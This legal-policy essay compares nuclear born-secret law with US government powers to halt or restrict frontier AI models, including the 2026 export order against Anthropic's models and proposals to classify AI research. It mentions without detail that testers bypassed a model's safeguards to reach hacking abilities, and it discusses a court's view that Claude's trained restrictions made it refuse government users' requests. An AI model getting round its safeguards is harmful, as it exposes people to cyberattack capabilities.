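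The decision is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and does not bind any other court. Warren made his findings without hearing a witness. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). No appeals court has considered whether Warren read the Act correctly or whether the injunction was constitutional.

Government lawyers can still cite Warren's decision, because it means at least one federal judge has held that section 224(b) covers publication in a magazine, that its terms are not too vague, and that section 232 can support an order against a journalist. The New York Review of Books noted that although the affair "ended in comedy", it produced the country's first preliminary injunction against publication in advance. That claim needs some qualification, since a court had blocked the former intelligence officer Victor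 Marchetti from publishing secrets in 1972. But Marchetti had promised to keep those secrets, and Warren's order went much further because it applied to people who owed the government no duty of secrecy.

### Critics and defenders

Morland argues that nuclear secrecy left voters in democracies unaware of what weapons their governments were building and what decisions they were making. On this view, secrecy does the most harm where the stakes are highest, because citizens cannot hold officials responsible for choices they don't know about. He also writes that early observers thought the government could not lose, but that its argument collapsed within six months.

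Goodale was more worried about the precedent than about the article. If the government was right about the statute, he wrote, it could also have stopped the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips from publishing his paper on the atomic bomb. But Goodale advised against pressing the case to a final decision, because he thought the courts were increasingly unfriendly to the press and that an article about the hydrogen bomb made a poor test case.

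Many people who normally defended the press agreed with the government, at least about this article. *The Washington Post* called the dispute "a real First Amendment loser" and told the magazine to forget about publishing. Alexander Bickel, who argued the Pentagon Papers case for the *Times*, had said in 1971 that he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. Even Ellsberg told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret.

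The best argument for letting the government block publication is that a working weapon design is more like a set of instructions than an opinion. Citizens can criticize a weapon without knowing how to make one, and punishing an author after publication protects no one if another country has already copied the design. If the law could never stop such a publication, the public would have to depend on the good judgment of every author and editor.

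Harris (2007), in *The First Amendment and the End of the World*, would let the government seize or restrict only the most dangerous kinds of information. The government would need a warrant before a seizure, and courts would have to review the seizure quickly afterward. His plan would have corrected some of the worst features of the 1979 case, in which a court barred the magazine from publishing for months on the basis of untested evidence. It would not settle how a judge should decide between experts who disagree about the danger.

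### Why the order failed

Warren's order applied to the magazine, its editors, Morland, and their employees and agents. It did not apply to Manning or Hansen, who were free to do their own research. To stop each new publisher, the government had to learn of its plans in advance and go back to court. It managed this with *The Daily Californian*, but Hansen had already sent his letter to other newspapers.

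The lawsuit encouraged people to look for the secret. Manning wrote his articles because of the case, and Hansen's letter was partly a protest against it. By suing, the government also revealed that Morland was substantially right.

In June the government insisted that only Morland's accurate and complete account was dangerous. In September it dropped the case after a newspaper printed Hansen's design, which was not as good. Perhaps officials decided that the two accounts together, or the publicity, had made further secrecy pointless. They may also have wanted to avoid an appeals court ruling.

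Congress held hearings on the case and left the born-secret provisions in place, but the government has been reluctant to use them to block publication again. In 2015 the Energy Department objected to passages in a memoir by Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. According to History News Network, the department did not try to compel changes or block publication. News of the dispute sent the book to the top of Amazon's rankings in physics and military technology.

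## What the government can already do to an AI developer

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most capable models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers that night. This is the closest the US government has come to halting a frontier model, and it relied on export law. Officials can also use emergency powers, procurement rules, defense production law and informal pressure, but none of these was designed to stop AI development.

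### The June order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying abilities. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic offered Mythos to a selected group of users and gave the general public Fable, which has more safeguards. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Fable had been out for three days when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter came at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no specific details of the security concern.

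The order applied to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The shutdown was worldwide partly because of how Anthropic registered its customers. R Street points out that users signed up with little more than an email address and could easily disguise their location. A developer that checked passports could obey a similar order and still serve Americans, so a second order might achieve much less.

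Late in June, the department let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and public access to Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would let federal officials test its future frontier models before release, a promise the department obtained through its power over exports.

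### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a complaint from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In Rasser (2026), *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, a former technology executive describes a 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

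*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the department reluctantly turned to export controls. He described the flaw as giving users a working cyber weapon.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known software weaknesses, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any workaround. The government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic conceded that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, but said outside testers had spent weeks on Fable without finding a method that defeated them broadly. It argued that if one narrow flaw justified a recall, no company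 could release a new frontier model.

The two sides agree that someone bypassed a safeguard, but disagree about whether this gave an attacker anything that other models did not already offer. No independent body has published a finding on that question. R Street takes the lack of similar action against GPT-5.5 as a sign that security was not the real reason. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive because, according to Sacks, Anthropic had also refused a request to act voluntarily. Such a refusal might explain why officials singled out Anthropic, but it would not show that its model was more dangerous.

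Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in a statute.

### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods and require a license for some exports. The bureau normally announces a new license requirement in a public rule, but it can also notify one company by private letter that a particular transaction now needs a license. That requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a federal rule.

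The bureau sends these "is informed" letters fairly often. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the usual pattern, in which a chip company learns that it needs a license to sell to particular buyers in China who may be involved in weapons work. The letter to Anthropic named no buyers and instead covered every foreign national, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented. It was also the first use of US export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

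The legal authority the department cited is hard to reconcile with the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, notes that the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. A hospital in Canada is outside that regulation on any reading, but the order cut it off too. The department did not say which military-intelligence uses it meant.

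It also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section suits a new AI model better because it doesn't depend on a list of hostile countries. But it still authorizes controls on exports, so the department would have to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

### Is using a model an export?

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled chip designs to a Brazilian colleague has, under this rule, exported them to Brazil. U.S. citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners for this purpose.

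The rule fits model weights well because, as Rozenshtein explains, the weights are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers receive only answers to their requests, not the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not its customers.

To apply its rules to customers, the department needed to treat each use of the model as a release of its underlying technology. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this interpretation a considerable stretch. The bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access alone does not release a technology, because it has not yet revealed how the technology works. The bureau has also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines, as a service the regulations don't cover.

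The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of the technology if customers can extract the model's abilities through ordinary use. In a technique called distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export rule, even though it poses a similar problem, since a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

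Rozenshtein suggests another legal argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, and some of a model's answers might qualify. That would support a control on dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use, including recipes and homework help, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

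In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. This also weakens the department's case, because the House would have had little reason to pass the bill if existing law already covered such use.

Anthropic might also have invoked an exemption for software that has already spread widely among the public, though this seems a poor fit because the public could use Fable but never had a copy. The government's position would also be difficult, because either using Fable counts as receiving its technology, in which case millions of people had already received it, or the company had released nothing.

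No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In the *Progressive* case, too, the government gave up its restriction before an appeals court could rule on the law behind it. The department can therefore send another letter on the same legal theory, and the next company will have to decide whether to obey before any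 judge has examined that theory.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury Department uses it to run economic sanctions. The act covers transactions and services, so in that respect it suits hosted AI models better than export law does. The sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services.

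Its main gap is an exemption called the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the Act to restrict "informational materials". Congress had books, films and news in mind, but a model's answers are mostly text, and Legion argued that the exemption covers Fable. The government could reply that a tool for finding flaws in software is closer to a machine than to a book. Whether the exemption applies might depend on how the customer was using the model, which would make a blanket ban hard to defend.

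An existing emergency order on information technology would not solve the problem because, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, it concerns imports and requires officials to identify particular countries or persons as foreign adversaries. More fundamentally, the Act requires a foreign interest in the transaction. A president could use it to stop a Chinese company from renting an American model, but it offers little basis for stopping an American company from training a model in the United States.

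### The supply-chain-risk designations

The government had tried earlier in the year to punish Anthropic by using its power as a customer. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply.

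Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes that let the department exclude suppliers from its information systems. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the two courts reached opposite results.

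The first statute, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under that law (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and found that a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms was not acting covertly. The undisputed evidence also showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. She noted that a senior official had emailed the company the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism.

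The second statute, from 2018, refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under that law in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The vote was two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He thought the department could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would perform in a military operation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

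The judges disagreed partly because of the difference between "an adversary" and "any person", but they also considered different risks. Lin asked whether Anthropic might sabotage a model that the military was already using, while Katsas asked whether a model might refuse an order because of how its maker had trained it. The risk Katsas considered applies to any developer that builds safeguards into its models, so the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to many developers besides Anthropic.

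Neither statute gives the government power over what a company sells to anyone else. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all commercial ties. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that they also conceded that a defense contractor could keep using Claude for its other work under the 2010 law. A designation can still do serious damage. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. No official could order a smaller company to stop training, but such a loss might leave it unable to pay for its next training run.

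### The Defense Production Act

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Congress passed this law in 1950 to let presidents direct industry during the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the government require a company to accept defense orders and fill them before its other work. Hegseth proposed declaring Anthropic essential to national security and making it supply Claude without the two restrictions. Lin pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with calling the company a threat.

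The Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company to supply its product, which is nearly the opposite of ordering the company to stop developing it. In theory, the government could use the Act to slow a developer down by giving other users priority for scarce chips. But that would be an indirect way to stop a training run, and a company could argue that the order had nothing to do with defense production.

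The Defense Production Act has been more useful for inspecting AI development than for halting it. In 2023 President Biden used the Act's information-gathering provisions to make companies report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A future president could require such reports again, even before a model is finished, if the provisions were in force at the time.

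### Why courts may want clearer authority

To use any of these statutes, the government would have to apply old language to a new purpose, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to accept that. An older limit comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him because a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or the Constitution, and his rested on neither. Justice Robert Jackson added in a concurring opinion that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when he acts against its will. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

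Under *Youngstown*, a president could not stop frontier training just by ordering it. But *Youngstown* protects a company less when the government acts as a customer. Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop its products. Judge Lin rejected that claim, though she ruled for the company on most others. She held that Anthropic's passing citations to a few procurement statutes did not show that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

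The major questions doctrine applies when the government does point to a statute. If an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance, the Supreme Court looks for clear authorization from Congress and will not accept a vague or marginal phrase. In 2022 the Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal under a little-used section of the Clean Air Act.

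In February 2026 the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow a president to impose tariffs, even though it lets him "regulate" imports. Rasser calls the major questions doctrine central to that ruling, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough. The practical lesson for an AI company is much the same either way, because all six refused to read a huge economic power into a general word.

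Legion made this argument against the June order. The argument is strong when the government uses export law to switch off a commercial service inside the United States, since Congress has never said that the law covers this. It would be much weaker against a letter forbidding Anthropic to send its weights to a laboratory in China, because export controls are meant for such transfers. Government lawyers would also argue, as the dissenters in the tariff case did, that courts should defer more to presidents on foreign affairs and national security. The June order concerned both foreign access and a domestic product, so a court could have ruled either way.

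### Voluntary review and the September accord

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump also signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to let the government test their frontier models for up to 30 days before release. R Street reports that he had dropped a plan for a 90-day testing period after industry leaders objected. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance" for developing or releasing new models.

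R Street describes the letter to Anthropic as the preclearance that the June 2 order had disclaimed. The letter is hard to reconcile with the order as policy, but the two do not conflict legally. The disclaimer means only that the section containing it creates no licensing power. It does not stop the Commerce Department from using powers it already has under another law.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute, because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets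 it first and when the public can have it.

On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord now has deadlines. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

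This most resembles licensing in the case of GPT-5.6, which its developer held back until officials approved it. But a developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, whereas starting up a reactor without a license is a crime. The government's main threat is another export letter, whose legal basis may not hold up in court. A company with enough money and patience might take that risk, but few will want to, especially those that sell to the government or, like Anthropic in June, are preparing to sell shares to the public.

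The informal system also lacks the hearings, court review and listed grounds for revocation that came with nuclear licenses. If an AI developer delays a release at officials' request, it has no formal decision to appeal and no public rule that states the standards. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use such a system to favor political allies, for example by giving one party early access to a new model before an election.

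Officials may also struggle to judge the models they receive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests them, had roughly 30 staff in July 2026, according to Rasser. It had still completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with five companies to test their models before release.

### Which tools reach training

The table compares these tools with the five powers that make up halt authority.

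| Tool | Forbid publication | Stop development | Withdraw a system in use | Take possession | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Perhaps, for weights not yet public | Only by keeping foreign staff away from the weights | Yes in practice, but on disputed authority | No | Only through promises made to get controls lifted |
| Emergency economic powers | Doubtful, because of the exemption for informational materials | Only where foreigners have an interest | Foreign users only, with the same exemption | Can freeze foreign-owned property | Records of foreign dealings |
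| Supply-chain-risk designation | No | No | Only from government systems and related contracts | No | No |
| Defense Production Act | No | Indirectly, by giving others priority for chips | No | Can compel supply | Yes, through required reports |
| Voluntary framework and accord | By request | No known commitment | By request | No | Yes, if the company agrees |

The government has shown the most power in getting models withdrawn, but even the June order stopped only one developer. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. They call the release a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so it can have influenced only the timing and the advertising. Still, customers who lost Fable had an alternative.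 William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls have repeatedly encouraged other countries to develop their own versions of controlled technologies, including encryption and night-vision equipment.

Export controls come closest to restricting AI development, because they can bar a laboratory's own researchers from its work. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite estimates that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that the June order barred most engineers from their own models. That overstates the effect, because many people born abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. But suddenly losing even a fifth of its engineers could badly delay a laboratory's training run.

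A company with enough American staff could keep developing models under an export rule. The June order applied to two finished models but not to Anthropic's others. It did not prevent citizens and permanent residents at the company from training a successor during the weeks when Fable was unavailable. The Commerce Department also could not have used an export rule to stop them, as long as the work and the weights stayed in the United States and no foreigner had access to either.

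## Whether AI research could be made secret by statute

Export law gives officials no clear way to stop an American researcher from publishing a better method of training a model. A born-secret rule for AI could give them that power, but Congress would have to pass it. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, though that may already include some of what a frontier model can produce.

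### What the 1954 Act may already cover

Zhang and Henderson write that if a model explains how to build a nuclear bomb, its developer may well be communicating Restricted Data. They say this holds even if the model pieced the explanation together from public sources, because the government made the same argument about Howard Morland's article and got an injunction. They add that the Energy Department or the NRC could subpoena a developer to find out what its model reveals.

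Zhang and Henderson suggest that if training has embedded nuclear secrets in an open-weight model in a form the public can retrieve, the model, or at least the weights that hold the information, may be born secret from that moment. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so in that case perhaps only the answers are secret. They conclude that the Act may already prohibit the release of some capable models.

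Their point about answers fits the statutory definition, because Congress wrote "all data" and did not require a human author. But officials have declassified a great deal of nuclear physics, and an answer that repeats a textbook is not Restricted Data. Developers often can't tell whether an answer is restricted, and people with access to the secrets aren't free to confirm a guess. A company therefore needs the Energy Department's help to test its model properly, and a test that draws out a real secret creates Restricted Data.

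Criminal liability is harder to establish, because section 224(b) requires reason to believe that harm or a foreign advantage will follow. Zhang and Henderson think a developer's public warnings could be used as evidence against it. They quote Anthropic's statement of October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to seeing real chemical, biological and nuclear risks from frontier models than it had been a year earlier. Such a forecast is weak evidence that a developer had reason to expect harm from any one answer. A letter from the Energy Department reporting that a model had produced a secret weapon design would be much stronger evidence. A company that published the weights after such a letter would be in roughly the position of *The Progressive*'s editors.

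The argument about weights has more serious problems. The weights contain a design in the ordinary sense only if the model has memorized it, for example from a leaked document. If the model can instead work out the design from the physics it has learned, the data seem to come into existence when it writes the answer, just as a physicist's brain is not Restricted Data before she does the calculation. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that it is unclear when such a synthesis becomes classified.

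Their distinction between open and closed models is also hard to find in the statute. Congress defined Restricted Data by subject, not by how easily people can get at it, so a bomb design in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. If a closed model's weights contain such a design, they are Restricted Data too, however good the model's filters are. The company would face legal trouble whenever it gave a copy to an engineer or a cloud provider without clearance. The distinction works better as a point about communication, since a company that keeps its weights private and blocks the dangerous answers has not communicated the design to anyone.

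Even if all these arguments succeeded, the definition would cover only nuclear content, not a model's knowledge of viruses or hacking, or the methods that make models more capable. A developer might comply by removing nuclear weapons material from the training data, and could then train a more powerful model.

Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Act may override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, because it has no clause preserving them. This warning may be too strong, since the Act says that its criminal provisions on Restricted Data leave other laws in force. Zhang and Henderson are less sure that secrecy is the right remedy. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to focus on later steps than on the information. For a bomb, the obvious later step is obtaining plutonium.

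### Two proposals for a new category

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* examines a classification system for AI research as well as licensing. Alex Mark, a fellow with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did most of the work, supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI says the subject is outside its team's expertise and calls the paper a starting point.

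The paper treats the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent, but finds that no agency now has the power to make AI research secret, so Congress would have to grant it in clear terms. An agency given that power would decide which research was sensitive, and the government could enforce those decisions largely through the procedures it already uses against leaks.

Speed is one of the paper's main concerns. A major federal rule can ordinarily take up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and another 90 days of review. Getting permission to collect standard information from ten or more companies can take 208 days. The paper urges Congress to exempt the agency from these steps. Even without those exemptions, a true born-secret rule would avoid some of the delay, because the research would be secret from the start and the agency would need rules mainly to release it.

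The paper expresses more doubt about enforcement. In 2023, Jack Teixeira leaked classified American assessments of the war in Ukraine in Discord chat rooms, and he later pleaded guilty. A researcher could pass on a training method just as easily, and the recipient could start using it at home. Prosecutors are also reluctant to bring such cases because a public trial may expose more secrets.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader measure, a treaty led by the United States and China. It would delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Article VIII would also limit research, and the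 commentary quotes the 1946 definition of restricted data as a precedent.

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable or dramatically cut the computing power they need
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or getting around the limits on training runs
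- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as either controlled, which scientists could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. The division could change these definitions, whereas Congress allowed the AEC only to narrow its category. Each country would need a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers, punish violations, and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries.

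Article VIII of the draft has no equivalent of the "undue risk" test for declassifying nuclear data, so a researcher would have to wait for the division to move the boundary between permitted and prohibited research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) suggests one procedure, in which researchers doing permitted work submit their results before publication and officials, perhaps helped by automated classifiers, check them for prohibited content.

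A more basic difference is that Article VIII of the draft treaty forbids conducting, funding, teaching or publishing the research it covers, whereas the born-secret rule forbids only sharing the results. In that respect, the treaty is closer to the 1946 ban on private production of fissionable material than to the secrecy section it quotes.

Scher and colleagues think a ban on research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative here. They cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could finish such a run in about a week. By then, a limit on large training runs would allow people to train the models it was meant to prevent.

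### Rewriting the definition for AI

If Congress kept the three-part structure of the 1954 definition but applied it to AI, it would need a substitute for plutonium, and AI has no exact counterpart. Chips are the scarce physical input, but someone needs the weights to run the finished system, so this version, called the subject wording, uses weights: *all data concerning (1) the design, training or use of frontier models; (2) the production of model weights; or (3) the use of model weights to provide a service, except data that the agency has released.*

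Congress could instead define the category by what the information does, as Article VIII does. An effect wording might cover *all data that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing power needed to train it.* A threshold wording would be narrower still: *the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and any unpublished method its developer used to train it.*

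The table shows whether each wording would make five kinds of information secret.

| Information | Subject wording | Effect wording | Threshold wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper on a new architecture | Yes, though anyone can read it | If the gain is large | No |
| Unpublished method for cheaper training | Yes | If the saving is large | If the developer of a large model used it |
| Weights of a frontier model | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
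| Safety finding | Yes | If it also improves capabilities | If it is part of the training method |
| Student's independent discovery | Yes | If the gain is large | No |

A law that defined secret research by subject would cover the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which has been public since 2017. A law that defined it by effect would cover the transformer too, because it cut the calculations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. Congress would need to exempt anything already published when the law took effect. Fixing the exemption to that date would prevent people from exempting later discoveries by posting them online.

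The effect wording could miss small improvements that add up. If a developer could combine ten training methods that each cut the computing requirement by 10 percent, without losing any of the benefit, the requirement would fall by about 65 percent, which is close to a year of average progress. Scher and colleagues list this steady accumulation first among the risks of continued research, yet an official who judged each paper separately might let all ten through.

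A court might decide that the effect wording leaves out weights because they aren't a method. Or it might decide that the wording covers them, because anyone who has the weights can skip training, which is the largest possible saving. A careful drafter would name them. The threshold wording names them, but it would also make secrets of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which each took somewhat more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. Both are open-weight models that people around the world have already downloaded.

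The safety finding could be a researcher's discovery that a popular model hides its mistakes when users phrase a request in a certain way. That is information about the use of a frontier model, so the subject wording would make it secret until the agency released it, and users might not be warned. The other wordings would usually not cover it. But safety research sometimes produces a technique that makes a model more reliable and therefore more useful, and the effect wording could cover that.

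The student is the hardest case. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed less computing power than eight H100s provide for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A student could rent that much. But she might not know whether her idea would work at scale, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Under the effect wording, the idea's legal status would depend on a large experiment she couldn't afford and might not be allowed to run. The subject wording would make the idea secret at once. But if Congress also copied section 224, sharing the idea in good faith might still not be a crime.

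Of the three wordings, only the subject wording works as a born-secret rule, because a researcher can apply it without measuring anything. It would also require the most declassification, including the material taught in nearly every machine learning course. The effect wording covers a smaller amount of harmless research, but someone has to judge the effect of the research before the rule can apply. Congress adopted the nuclear rule so that protection would not have to wait for that kind of judgment.

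### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, so secrecy was never the government's only protection. AI developers similarly need chips, but many businesses own them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world. The comparison is closer at larger scale, because a developer who wants to confirm that an idea works on a frontier model needs far more computing power, which is easier to detect. Scher proposes that inspectors check training on large clusters for unfamiliar methods, so that a covert group could not use its discoveries there.

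In 1946, the government owned nearly all the bomb material, and people working under its security rules had made the important discoveries. Today's AI secrets belong to the companies developing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies. They also quote the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A government could investigate 5,000 people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

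*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that companies increasingly keep new algorithms unpublished for commercial reasons. A secrecy law would therefore change less at the leading companies than it would have a decade ago, and might mostly affect universities and developers of open models. It would still have to deal with employees who change jobs. Scher notes that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge, so an engineer could remember it without taking any documents.

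Secrecy also does more harm when a discovery has many uses. A detailed weapon design has few civilian uses. An improvement in training might help a hospital, a translation service and a weapons laboratory equally, so keeping it secret would deny it to all of them. Article VIII exempts specific applications to limit this harm, but many applications now run on general-purpose models. The AEC had a milder version of the problem with reactors, and officials dealt with it by declassifying most of the civilian information.

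Much AI knowledge is already public, and foreign developers are publishing more. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes a family of open-source models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them, V4-Pro, costs about $0.44 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), compared with $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An American secrecy law could not stop DeepSeek from publishing. Scher expects that if the leading developers stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders could learn only from the open-source community, which he estimates is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

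An AI model can reveal some of what its developer knows. In April 2026 testimony to a House committee, Mahmood described how Chinese developers use fraudulent accounts to distill American models into near-frontier models. A secrecy rule for research papers would not prevent this. The government would also have to restrict access to the models, and most of a developer's customers would object. Hydrogen bomb development, unlike commercial AI development, did not depend on sales to the public.

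A born-secret rule modeled on the nuclear one would also exclude many foreign researchers, because it would require clearances they could not get. The June 2026 order briefly had a similar effect, since it also shut out Anthropic's foreign staff. FAS's *Emerging Technology* criticizes existing research-security rules for shutting out talented people with international ties while failing to protect the ideas. A classification law would at least apply to the ideas, but it would shut out more of the people, some of whom would presumably move to laboratories in other countries.

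### What secrecy achieved against the Soviet Union

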